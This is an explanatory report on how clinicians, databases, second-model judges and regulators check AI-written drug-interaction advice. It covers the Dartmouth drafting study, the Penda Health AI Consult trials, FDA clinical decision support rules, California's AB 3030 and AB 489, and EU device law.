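Clinicians can also reject or fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians worked through fictional cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some later trials found larger benefits. *Real-Time Artificial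 Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that AI support helps more when physicians are trained in AI or when the software is part of a collaborative workflow.

These results have led some researchers to question whether humans should correct AI at all. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, as reported by *Medical Economics*, argues that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, having humans correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. The reasoning is that a checker who is wrong more often than the model will tend to overrule more correct answers than incorrect ones, unless they can tell the two apart.

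This argument applies best to a direct question about two named drugs, where a strong model may well know more than a hurried GP. It is weaker for a patient's whole treatment, where a clinician can allow for gaps in the record, as with the NHS patient whose insulin came from a hospital. Average scores also don't show how serious the errors are. A pharmacist who sometimes overrules good advice could still be worth having if they catch the few potentially fatal ones.

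### The cost of checking

A model saves time only if reviewing its text takes less work than writing it. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated that work at Dartmouth by comparing AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to patients' messages. They calculated the precision P, which is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and the recall R, which is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. They combined the two in the usual way:

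F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best commercial model the researchers tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. A clinician would therefore delete about 80% of its draft and still have to write 57% of the reply. Its average F1 was 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

For comparison, a colleague's reply scored only 0.24 when the researchers treated it as a draft. Clinicians often answer the same message differently, and the measure counts a harmless difference in content the same as a dangerous error. The score is therefore a better measure of how much clinicians would want to change the drafts than of how safe the drafts are.

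Clinicians asked about the patient's medicines in 30% of their replies, while three small models without special instructions did so in 5% of their drafts. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. If a draft explains an interaction without asking what else the patient takes, the doctor has to notice that the question is missing.

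Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote that she had constant nausea. The AI's draft reply suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, but a physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

The university's article also reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. The researchers did not time anyone, so this is still a prediction. A simple formula shows when it would be true. If writing from scratch takes w minutes, reading and checking the draft takes c minutes, and the doctor has to rewrite a share e of the message, then the draft saves time only if

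c + ew < w, or e < 1 − c/w

If a doctor needs five minutes to write a reply and two minutes to check an AI draft of it, the draft saves time only if the doctor rewrites less than 60% of it. If checking takes four minutes, the limit falls to 20%. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that physicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft to benefit substantially. Time spent looking up the interaction doesn't count as extra if the doctor would have looked it up anyway.

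The time savings measured so far are small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a study at New York University in which AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-written drafts. It found that nearly all drafts needed editing and that time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

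Looking up one interaction in the BNF could easily use up those 20 seconds. Larger time savings may not be good either, because doctors save the most time by sending a draft unread. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 80% of the doctors agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, but the doctors as a group missed most of the errors.

### How explanations can make checking worse

An explanation should make an answer easier to check, because a pharmacist can compare the mechanism it describes with what they know. The evidence for this is mixed. Healthcare Dive describes a study in *JAMA* in which clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model improved their accuracy, and explanations improved it further. When the researchers used a systematically biased model, accuracy fell, and explanations did not significantly help.

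*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Language models may be especially persuasive because they write fluently. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly.

A wrong explanation of a drug interaction can easily sound convincing. Suppose a model states that a patient must stop rosuvastatin during a course of clarithromycin because clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, which makes statins build up. A pharmacist has read about that mechanism many times, and it is true of simvastatin, but it does not apply to rosuvastatin, which patients can keep taking. Someone who checks only whether clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4 will find support for the model's answer. It is more useful to check whether CYP3A4 breaks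 down rosuvastatin.

Ashoo also points out that an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, because the model generates the explanation too. MARD's reasoning steps, for instance, often did not match its final answers, so a pharmacist who approves an explanation still has to check the recommendation separately.

### Designs that improve checking

Clinicians can reduce anchoring by recording their own judgement before they see the model's. A pharmacist might note that an interaction is serious and that the patient should pause one drug, then open the model's answer and investigate any difference. Judging first takes as long as working without the model, so it can reduce errors but doesn't save time. It makes most sense for drugs such as methotrexate and tacrolimus, where a mistake can do great harm.

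A cited source saves time if it leads directly to the passage about the two drugs. A link to a long product leaflet is less useful because a busy clinician may not search it. Seugling recommends checking the dose and then opening the source. Opening the source is necessary because it may not support the claim it is cited for. In a 2026 study that Ashoo cites, the evidence supported only 60–65% of what three OpenAI models, including GPT-5, wrote in medical assessments.

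Checkers also need time set aside. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* lists high workload and fatigue among the causes of dispensing errors. But the physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far more than most clinicians have for a message, and flawed advice still misled them. Extra time is therefore most likely to help if the clinician spends it consulting an independent source instead of rereading the model's text.

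Fewer trivial warnings would give pharmacists more time to check each of the others. A pharmacist with an hour can spend one minute on each of 60 warnings or five minutes on each of 12, and a minute is rarely enough to consult a reference and phone a prescriber. Clinicians already ignore most alerts from older software, so if a model adds more, they will probably learn to ignore its warnings too. But someone has to decide which warnings to hide, and a hospital that showed only "major" interactions would hide different ones depending on which database it used.

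## Checks by software: interaction databases, retrieval and second models

A pharmacist who checks an interaction explanation spends much of the time looking up the drugs in a reference. Software can do the same lookup for every answer before anyone reads it. A second language model can also review the first one's text. These checks catch many errors about drugs, but they cannot supply facts missing from a patient's record, such as insulin supplied by a hospital.

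### A layered check, step by step

Suppose a patient in Britain asks a chatbot, "Can I take Klaricid with my simvastatin?" Klaricid is a brand of clarithromycin. A careful system would handle the question in six steps.

The software first picks out the drug names, usually by comparing the words with a dictionary of medicines. An invented name such as "dimicillin" matches nothing, so the software can catch it and ask the patient to copy the name from the box. Matching programs also allow for misspellings, and one that accepts too large a difference in spelling may match a garbled name to a different real drug.

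Next, the software converts each name to a standard code for its active ingredient, so that "Klaricid" and "clarithromycin" lead to the same record. A correct code for Monomil XL would have prevented the false ingredients in the NHS test. *Enhancing Medication Safety with LLMs* (De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis) describes an Italian prototype, HELIOT, that uses a list of synonyms for 1,035 ingredients for this step.

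A wrong code is hard to detect because every later step can work correctly on the wrong drug. Flomax, for example, is a prostate medicine in the United States but an anti-inflammatory painkiller in Italy. If an Italian patient on methotrexate asked about Flomax and the software used the American code, it would produce an accurate explanation of the wrong pair of drugs. Showing the ingredient beside the brand name gives the reader a chance to notice the error. An ingredient code can also omit the medicine's form, which matters for a skin treatment like retapamulin.

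The software then looks up the pair in an interaction database. For clarithromycin and simvastatin, it finds a serious interaction and gives the model the correct entry, even if the model would have denied the interaction without it. When the database has no entry, the software should report only that it found none. Entries can also be out of date or added late, as with the nine severe interactions that journals had reported but DrugBank lacked.

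Checking drugs in pairs can miss dangers that involve three or more. For example, if the body removes a drug through two enzymes, a medicine that blocks one enzyme may do little harm, but adding another that blocks the second could make the drug build up. Ten medicines form 45 pairs but 120 groups of three, and databases have entries for very few such groups.

In the fourth and fifth steps, the software gives the entry to the language model, which writes the explanation. The model may follow a pattern from its training instead of the entry, for example by advising the patient to watch for muscle pain when the entry recommends pausing simvastatin. The risk is greatest when the lookup returns nothing, because the model can write an explanation from its training alone. In that case, it is safer for the software to skip the model and show a fixed message saying that the database has no record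 of the pair and that a pharmacist should check it.

Finally, the software breaks the explanation into separate statements and compares each with the entry. This can catch a "decrease" that should be "increase", an error that barely lowers text-overlap scores. It won't catch an omission unless the software also checks that every essential part of the entry appears in the explanation. Neither check can catch a mistake in the entry itself.

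A series of fairly reliable steps still has a noticeable overall error rate. If each of the six steps worked 98% of the time and failures were independent, all six would work for about 89% of questions (0.98⁶).

For a question about two drugs, a developer could display the database entry and avoid the errors that come from rewriting it. A language model is more useful when the entry is too technical for a patient or when someone needs the advice from several entries combined. Combined advice is harder to check, because no single entry contains the right answer.

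### Retrieval systems tested on drug questions

*A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes DrugGPT, a retrieval system built from three language models. The first works out what information a question requires, the second finds it in material from Drugs.com, the NHS website and PubMed, and the third writes an answer that shows its sources. In the developers' own test of 1,000 drug pairs, half of them interacting, DrugGPT gave the right yes-or-no answer for 97.1%, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4 and 68.1% for Claude 3 Opus.

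DrugGPT runs on a model from the GPT-3.5 generation, so most of its advantage must come from the retrieved information. Interactions with the 2023 version of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine were too recent for the general models to have learned. DrugGPT got 93.5% of these right, compared with 56.5% for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions about drugs, its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.5% when the questions covered drug classes absent from its training data.

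For the interaction test, the developers chose the interacting pairs from the most common interactions, which a reference is most likely to list, and compared DrugGPT only with other language models. An ordinary database lookup might have done just as well. The test also scored only the yes-or-no answers, not the explanations.

ClinicalKey AI, a commercial product for clinicians, retrieves passages from the medical publisher Elsevier's books and journals. In Elsevier's own evaluation, *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, 41 physicians and pharmacists graded 426 answers to clinical questions of all kinds. They marked 95.5% as correct and two (0.47%) as potentially harmful. With only two, the true rate of potentially harmful answers could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 1.7%. The grading was also quite subjective, since the first two reviewers agreed in only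 60.6% of evaluations.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) tested the same product on 280 known interactions, using Lexidrug (formerly Lexicomp) as the standard.

| | ClinicalKey AI | Lexidrug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advised avoiding the combination | 174 pairs | 110 pairs |
| Advised modifying treatment | 32 pairs | 108 pairs |
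| Rated the evidence "high" | 85% | 23.5% |
| Named an alternative drug | 278 pairs | 150 pairs |

The two sources agreed on the mechanism for more than 99% of drug pairs, but "mechanism" here meant only whether the interaction was pharmacokinetic or pharmacodynamic. An explanation that reversed which drug raised the other's level would still have counted as a match. Both sources advised against combining simvastatin with drugs that strongly block CYP3A4.

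The evidence ratings are the most worrying result. The researchers suggest that the model treated articles in respected journals as strong evidence even when they described only a few patients. A doctor who saw "avoid" beside a "high" evidence rating might stop a treatment that needed only a change of dose or timing. For example, some cancer drugs are absorbed less well when patients take acid reducers. Lexidrug often advises managing this interaction, while ClinicalKey AI tended to advise stopping the acid reducer. The alternatives also need checking, because the researchers counted them without judging whether they were suitable.

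*Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients* (Sivakumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to ordinary hospital work. It compared Katana AI, a language model specialised for healthcare, with pharmacists and ChatGPT on the medication charts of 39 surgical patients, using the BNF as the standard. Katana AI flagged 125 interactions, of which 117 (93.6%) were correct. Pharmacists scored 85.9%, and ChatGPT scored substantially lower. A review took Katana AI 32 seconds on average and a pharmacist almost four minutes.

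These percentages are positive predictive values, so they do not show how many interactions Katana AI missed. Some of its eight "wrong" flags might have been right by another reference, because the databases overlap so little. The patients took seven or eight medicines each. Katana AI raised about three flags per patient, and someone still had to decide what to do about them.

### Alert fatigue

Hospitals and clinics have used interaction databases in prescribing software for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, the software looks up each pair of drugs and displays a warning if it finds an entry. Most of this software reads only coded information, not doctors' free-text notes, as *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) points out. So it may give the same warning for a patient starting two drugs as for one who has taken both for years under regular monitoring.

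Clinicians override between 43.7% and 97% of prescribing alerts, according to research cited by De Vito and colleagues. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent databases among the reasons. An override can be the right decision, for example when the doctor has already arranged blood tests. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes alert fatigue, in which repeated false alarms make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss warnings that could prevent harm.

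The form of an alert affects whether it stops a prescription. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from one hospital whose software checked prescriptions for many kinds of problem. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The software issued more than 50,000 reminders, about 42% of all alerts. Mandatory alerts probably stopped so many prescriptions both because they were hard to bypass and because doctors found them useful.

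It is also unclear how much conventional alerts help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research from 1990 through 2024, found only eight controlled studies and called the effect on patient outcomes unproven.

A language model might reduce alert fatigue by reading the notes that older software ignores. HELIOT does this for allergies and other adverse reactions to a drug, but not for interactions between drugs. If the notes show that a patient has since tolerated a related medicine, it can replace a pop-up with a quieter message or show nothing. In its developers' test, HELIOT produced 50.2% fewer interruptive alerts than a traditional system would have. The test used 1,000 synthetic cases, and HELIOT still raised an interruptive alert in 455 of them, so the traditional system would have raised one in more than 900.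 Real prescriptions would trigger alerts much less often, and real notes are messier than synthetic ones.

The same method could hide a warning that a patient needs. Someone may have tolerated simvastatin with another drug at 20 mg a day, but that is poor evidence of safety at 80 mg or after their kidneys begin to fail. Filtering alerts can nevertheless prevent more harm than it causes if clinicians pay more attention to the remaining ones. Let a₀ be the share of important alerts that clinicians act on without the filter, a₁ the share they act on when the filter is in use, and h the share of important alerts that the filter hides. The filter helps if

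(1 − h) × a₁ > a₀

If clinicians act on 10% of important alerts and the filter hides a tenth of them, clinicians will still act on more important alerts in total if they respond to more than about 11% of those left. That seems achievable, but halving the number of alerts does not guarantee it. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes proposed remedies, including filters that learn from each prescriber's responses, as feasible in single-site studies. But a filter that learns from overrides could learn to hide the warnings that clinicians dismiss out of habit.

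A hospital that uses a filter should save the alerts the filter hides and have pharmacists review a sample, because doctors cannot reconsider alerts they never see. The number of warnings also depends on the model. For the 280 drug pairs in the Lexidrug comparison, pop-ups based on ClinicalKey AI's ratings would include 64 more "avoid" warnings than pop-ups based on Lexidrug's.

### A second model as judge

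Developers can also use a second language model to check an explanation for errors. If that model has the database entry, it can carry out the final step of the layered check by comparing each statement with the entry. Without the entry, it has to rely on its training, so a finding of no errors is much weaker evidence that the explanation is correct.

In *Improving drug-drug interaction prediction via in-context learning and judging*, Qi, Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge other models' interaction predictions. The combined system reached an AUC of 0.642 without worked examples and 0.788 with them. AUC is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen interacting drug pair higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The system did better than the other models in the test, but even with examples it would score the wrong pair higher in about one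 in five such comparisons.

Judging an explanation may be harder than judging a yes-or-no prediction. In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, researchers used GPT-4o to evaluate AI-written reasoning about fertility treatment. GPT-4o missed subtle but clinically critical flaws, and the researchers recommend blind review by experts.

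Two models may also make the same mistakes, because developers train most large models on overlapping collections of web pages, books and papers. If many of those pages recommend spacing doses apart as a general precaution, one model may suggest it for simvastatin and clarithromycin, and another may approve the suggestion. A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss these mistakes. The table shows two judges that each review 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong.

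| | Errors independent of the first model's | Errors shared with the first model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 | 50 |
| Right answers rejected | 90 | 50 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Both judges grade 900 answers correctly, but the one that shares the first model's errors misses five times as many mistakes. A developer should therefore measure how many of the first model's actual errors the judge catches. Using a judge from another company may help, though the two models' training data could still overlap. Giving the judge a database entry is probably more effective, because the entry comes from outside both models.

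### When a model checks the clinician

In the systems described so far, software or a person checks a model's answer, but at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, a model checks the clinician's work. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review what a clinician enters in the patient's record. A green tick indicates no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led the clinician to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

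Penda randomly assigned AI Consult to half its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over a reported 39,849 visits, although the group totals in the paper add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

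Many errors remained after these reductions. The paper's figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. A green final rating for treatment from the tool was weak reassurance, because physicians still found treatment errors in 33.6% of those visits. The rate was 68.1% when the rating was red, so the colours did help identify riskier visits.

In the software's first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by about 4%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then coached its staff, showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, and made the software faster. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group, where the software ran without showing its alerts.

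In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool did not feel better after eight days, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. The table shows the reduction in errors according to each type of rater.

| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
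| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The models' ratings generally showed more improvement from the tool than the physicians' ratings did. One explanation is that GPT-4.1 and o3 share preferences with GPT-4o, the related model that had advised the clinicians. Another is that the physicians' ratings were noisier, which would make a real improvement look smaller. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, and the models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. The study cannot separate these explanations, so the physicians' lower figures are safer to use.

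*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda, which enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinicians. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription.

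Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics; one clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit, and it was too small to rule out rare harms.

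The tool improved the quality of clinicians' notes, including their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. It made no clear difference to whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, though antibiotic spending fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

Clinicians in this trial often failed to follow good advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 716. The panel also judged the advice in 42 alerts (4.2%) to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so following every red alert would have caused problems too.

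*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a Nigerian study, suggests why better notes may not lead to better outcomes. At two clinics, 21 health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback, and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

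The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that would have come back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases.

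The physicians in Korom and colleagues' study also saw only the notes, so some of the reported improvement may reflect better record-keeping. The Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's clinicians and used a different tool, so the result may not transfer directly. The model gave them an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

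## What the law asks of disclaimers and professional review

A developer can add database checks or have pharmacists review its model's answers even if no law requires it. Whether it must also show a regulator that the product is safe depends largely on whether the software is a medical device. A "not medical advice" disclaimer does not settle that, because regulators judge what the product is for from the developer's claims, the software's design and how the company sells it.

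### Intended use and the Whoop case

Under US law, a device includes any product that its maker intends to be used to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA regulates devices as well as medicines, and its dispute with Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands, shows how it infers what a maker intends.

Whoop's wristband gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company argued that this was a wellness feature, and it displayed disclaimers. The FDA replied in its *Warning Letter* (2025) that a blood-pressure estimate is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It pointed to a gauge with coloured target ranges and to Whoop's statement that higher blood pressure may indicate poor sleep. The FDA held that the disclaimers could not outweigh this design, and it cited people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers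 did not work.

The FDA closed the case in mid-2026, after Whoop had changed both the feature and its labelling. The closing letter, which SGB Media reprints in *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, also refers to new guidance on wellness products. In the letter, the FDA says only that it does not intend to enforce device rules against the modified version. It does not concede that the original feature was exempt. Wording can therefore help a company, but in this case the product and the policy changed too, so nobody can tell how much the wording alone helped.

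OpenAI made a similar declaration in January 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's health records. Its website stated that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Two student authors argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that ChatGPT Health is legally a medical device anyway. They point out that the FDA can consider how customers actually use a product, and that a company that leaves out safeguards against medical use has made a design choice.

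That is plausible, but it goes further than the Whoop letter. There, the FDA relied mainly on what the feature was built to produce and cited customers' behaviour as support. A general chatbot can produce a diagnosis or a shopping list, so its purpose is harder to infer from its design. A version that reads a patient's medication list and explains which drugs interact is much easier to classify.

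### The US exemption for clinicians' software

In 2016 Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. To be excluded, the software has to meet all four conditions in the table. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains each condition.

| Condition | What it means for an interaction checker |
| --- | --- |
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | A medicine list and a single kidney test result are acceptable, but continuous glucose readings are not |
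| It displays or analyses medical information | The patient's record, drug labels and clinical guidelines all qualify |
| It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations | A checker for pharmacists can qualify, but the same checker for patients cannot |
| It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software | The pharmacist needs to see the source and why it applies to this patient |

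Conventional interaction software, which lets a clinician enter several drug names and see the known interactions, is among the FDA's examples of exempt functions, provided it also meets the fourth condition. The agency adds that interaction alerts should link directly to a trusted, current source, such as the official drug label.

The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show what is missing from the patient's data. This addresses the most common failure in the NHS medication reviews, which was overconfidence when information was missing.

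A chatbot that answers from its training has no source passage to show, and a rationale it generates is no substitute. Retrieving sources makes the condition easier to meet, though a citation may not be enough. In one FDA example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies counts as a device because the doctor cannot open the full studies or see which ones best match the patient.

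ExDDI would have more trouble avoiding regulation as a device if a hospital used it to warn doctors about a new drug, because no reference entry would support the warning. The FDA's examples concern known interactions, and the agency expects the information to come from well-understood and accepted sources. A developer would probably have to treat such a product as a device, even with a clear instruction to practitioners to use their own judgement.

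The guidance dates from 6 January 2026, with a minor correction on 29 January. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, concludes that the guidance is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. The FDA's position is that software fails the third condition if it gives one specific treatment instruction instead of options. In a change that matters for interaction advice, the agency now does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

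A doctor whose patient takes simvastatin usually has at least two options: prescribe a different antibiotic or pause the statin. Software that presents both for the doctor to consider carries less legal risk than software that displays the instruction "Stop simvastatin." Presenting options is probably safer for patients too, judging by the NHS model's advice to stop verapamil immediately.

A product can also lose its exemption if it is meant for urgent decisions, because a clinician in a hurry has too little time to review the reasoning. For example, the FDA treats software as a device if it uses a patient's symptoms and blood level of digoxin, a heart drug, to judge whether the patient has been poisoned and needs an antidote. An interaction check during a routine prescription is different because the doctor usually has time to open the source.

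An important weakness of the exemption is that it depends on whether the software is designed to make independent review possible, and clinicians may not carry out that review. The FDA recognises automation bias in its guidance and notes that some developers may need to test how people use their software. But an exempt product can reach clinicians without the FDA examining its accuracy, so a hospital should not treat "not a medical device" as a sign of quality. The government can withdraw the exemption from a function it finds reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

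### Tools for patients

Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers does not qualify for the exemption, and under the FDA's guidance it meets the definition of a device. However, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for much of this software. It publishes a list of the lower-risk functions this policy covers, even though they may be devices. One function on the list gives patients a report on drug interactions based on their age, sex, diagnosis and current medicines. Another tells users whether the literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug.

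A patient-facing interaction checker can therefore be a device that nobody has to submit for review. The FDA could reverse this policy without a new law. The only dated entry on the list is from August 2016, long before chatbots could write such reports.

It is unclear how far the policy covers a chatbot that also tells the patient what to do. In *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, the FDA says its lenient treatment applies to tools that help patients manage a condition "without providing specific treatment suggestions". An answer that wrongly reports no interaction between simvastatin and clarithromycin looks like mere information, but the correct advice to pause simvastatin looks like a treatment suggestion. A developer that wanted to stay within the policy might therefore leave out the advice the patient most needs.

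The FDA addressed generative AI directly in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. It proposes to judge risk on two scales: where the software falls between giving information and acting by itself, and how much harm a wrong output could do. An interaction explanation for a patient would score low on the first scale but could score high on the second.

The FDA's discussion paper does not change any rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper also leaves open which functions are devices, and that formal guidance could take months or years. The FDA's paper is clearer that a company building a device on another firm's language model would have to evaluate the finished product. The model's developer could voluntarily file technical information with the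 FDA for that company to cite.

### One message under two California laws

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires these messages to include a disclaimer that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a human. According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the disclaimer must appear at the beginning of an email and stay visible throughout an online chat. The disclaimer and instructions are not required if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

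AB 489 has been in force since January 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), it bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed professional is providing the advice. This applies to both their advertising and the way the product works.

Suppose a Californian clinic uses a model to write, "Please pause your simvastatin while you take clarithromycin, and restart it when the course ends."

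| | Clinic sends it without review | Licensed doctor reads and reviews it first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AB 3030 | It must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human | It needs no disclaimer or contact instructions |
| AB 489 | It must not be signed "your pharmacist" or otherwise imply that a licensed person gave the advice | The doctor can sign it, because a licensed person really is giving the advice |

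Neither law requires the message to be correct. If the model had written that the two drugs were safe when taken twelve hours apart, the clinic could comply with both laws and still endanger the patient.

The exemption for reviewed messages also rests on the assumption that review works, although the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed most of the errors in AI-written drafts. If a Californian doctor misses an error in a draft and sends it, the patient gets a wrong message signed by the doctor, with no AI disclaimer. There is still a reasonable case for the exemption, because general disclaimers seem to change behaviour little and a doctor who signs a message accepts responsibility for it. But a clinic should not treat the exemption as evidence that its doctors catch mistakes.

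AB 489 applies to developers of public chatbots, but AB 3030 does not cover someone who asks ChatGPT about their medicines at home, because OpenAI is not a clinic. California's two medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break AB 3030, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024).

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

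European law has no equivalent of the US exemption for clinicians' software. In *Snitem v Philips France* (2017), which concerned a Philips program for intensive care and anaesthesia, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a function that uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though the software does not act on the body. An interaction checker may therefore be a medical device in France even if the FDA would exempt it because a pharmacist can review the basis for its warnings.

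A simple digital reference book is usually not a medical device. EU guidance distinguishes software that only stores information or performs a simple search from software that processes data for the benefit of an individual patient. A search page that displays the entry for two drugs is close to the first kind. A language model that reads a patient's record and writes advice for that person is clearly the second kind, if its maker intends it for medical use.

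Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. It is in class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible damage. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess software in any of these classes before sale. False reassurance about some drug pairs can kill, so a manufacturer would need a good argument for a low class.

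The EU's AI Act adds further duties in stages. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act sets stricter duties, including risk management and human oversight, for AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028.

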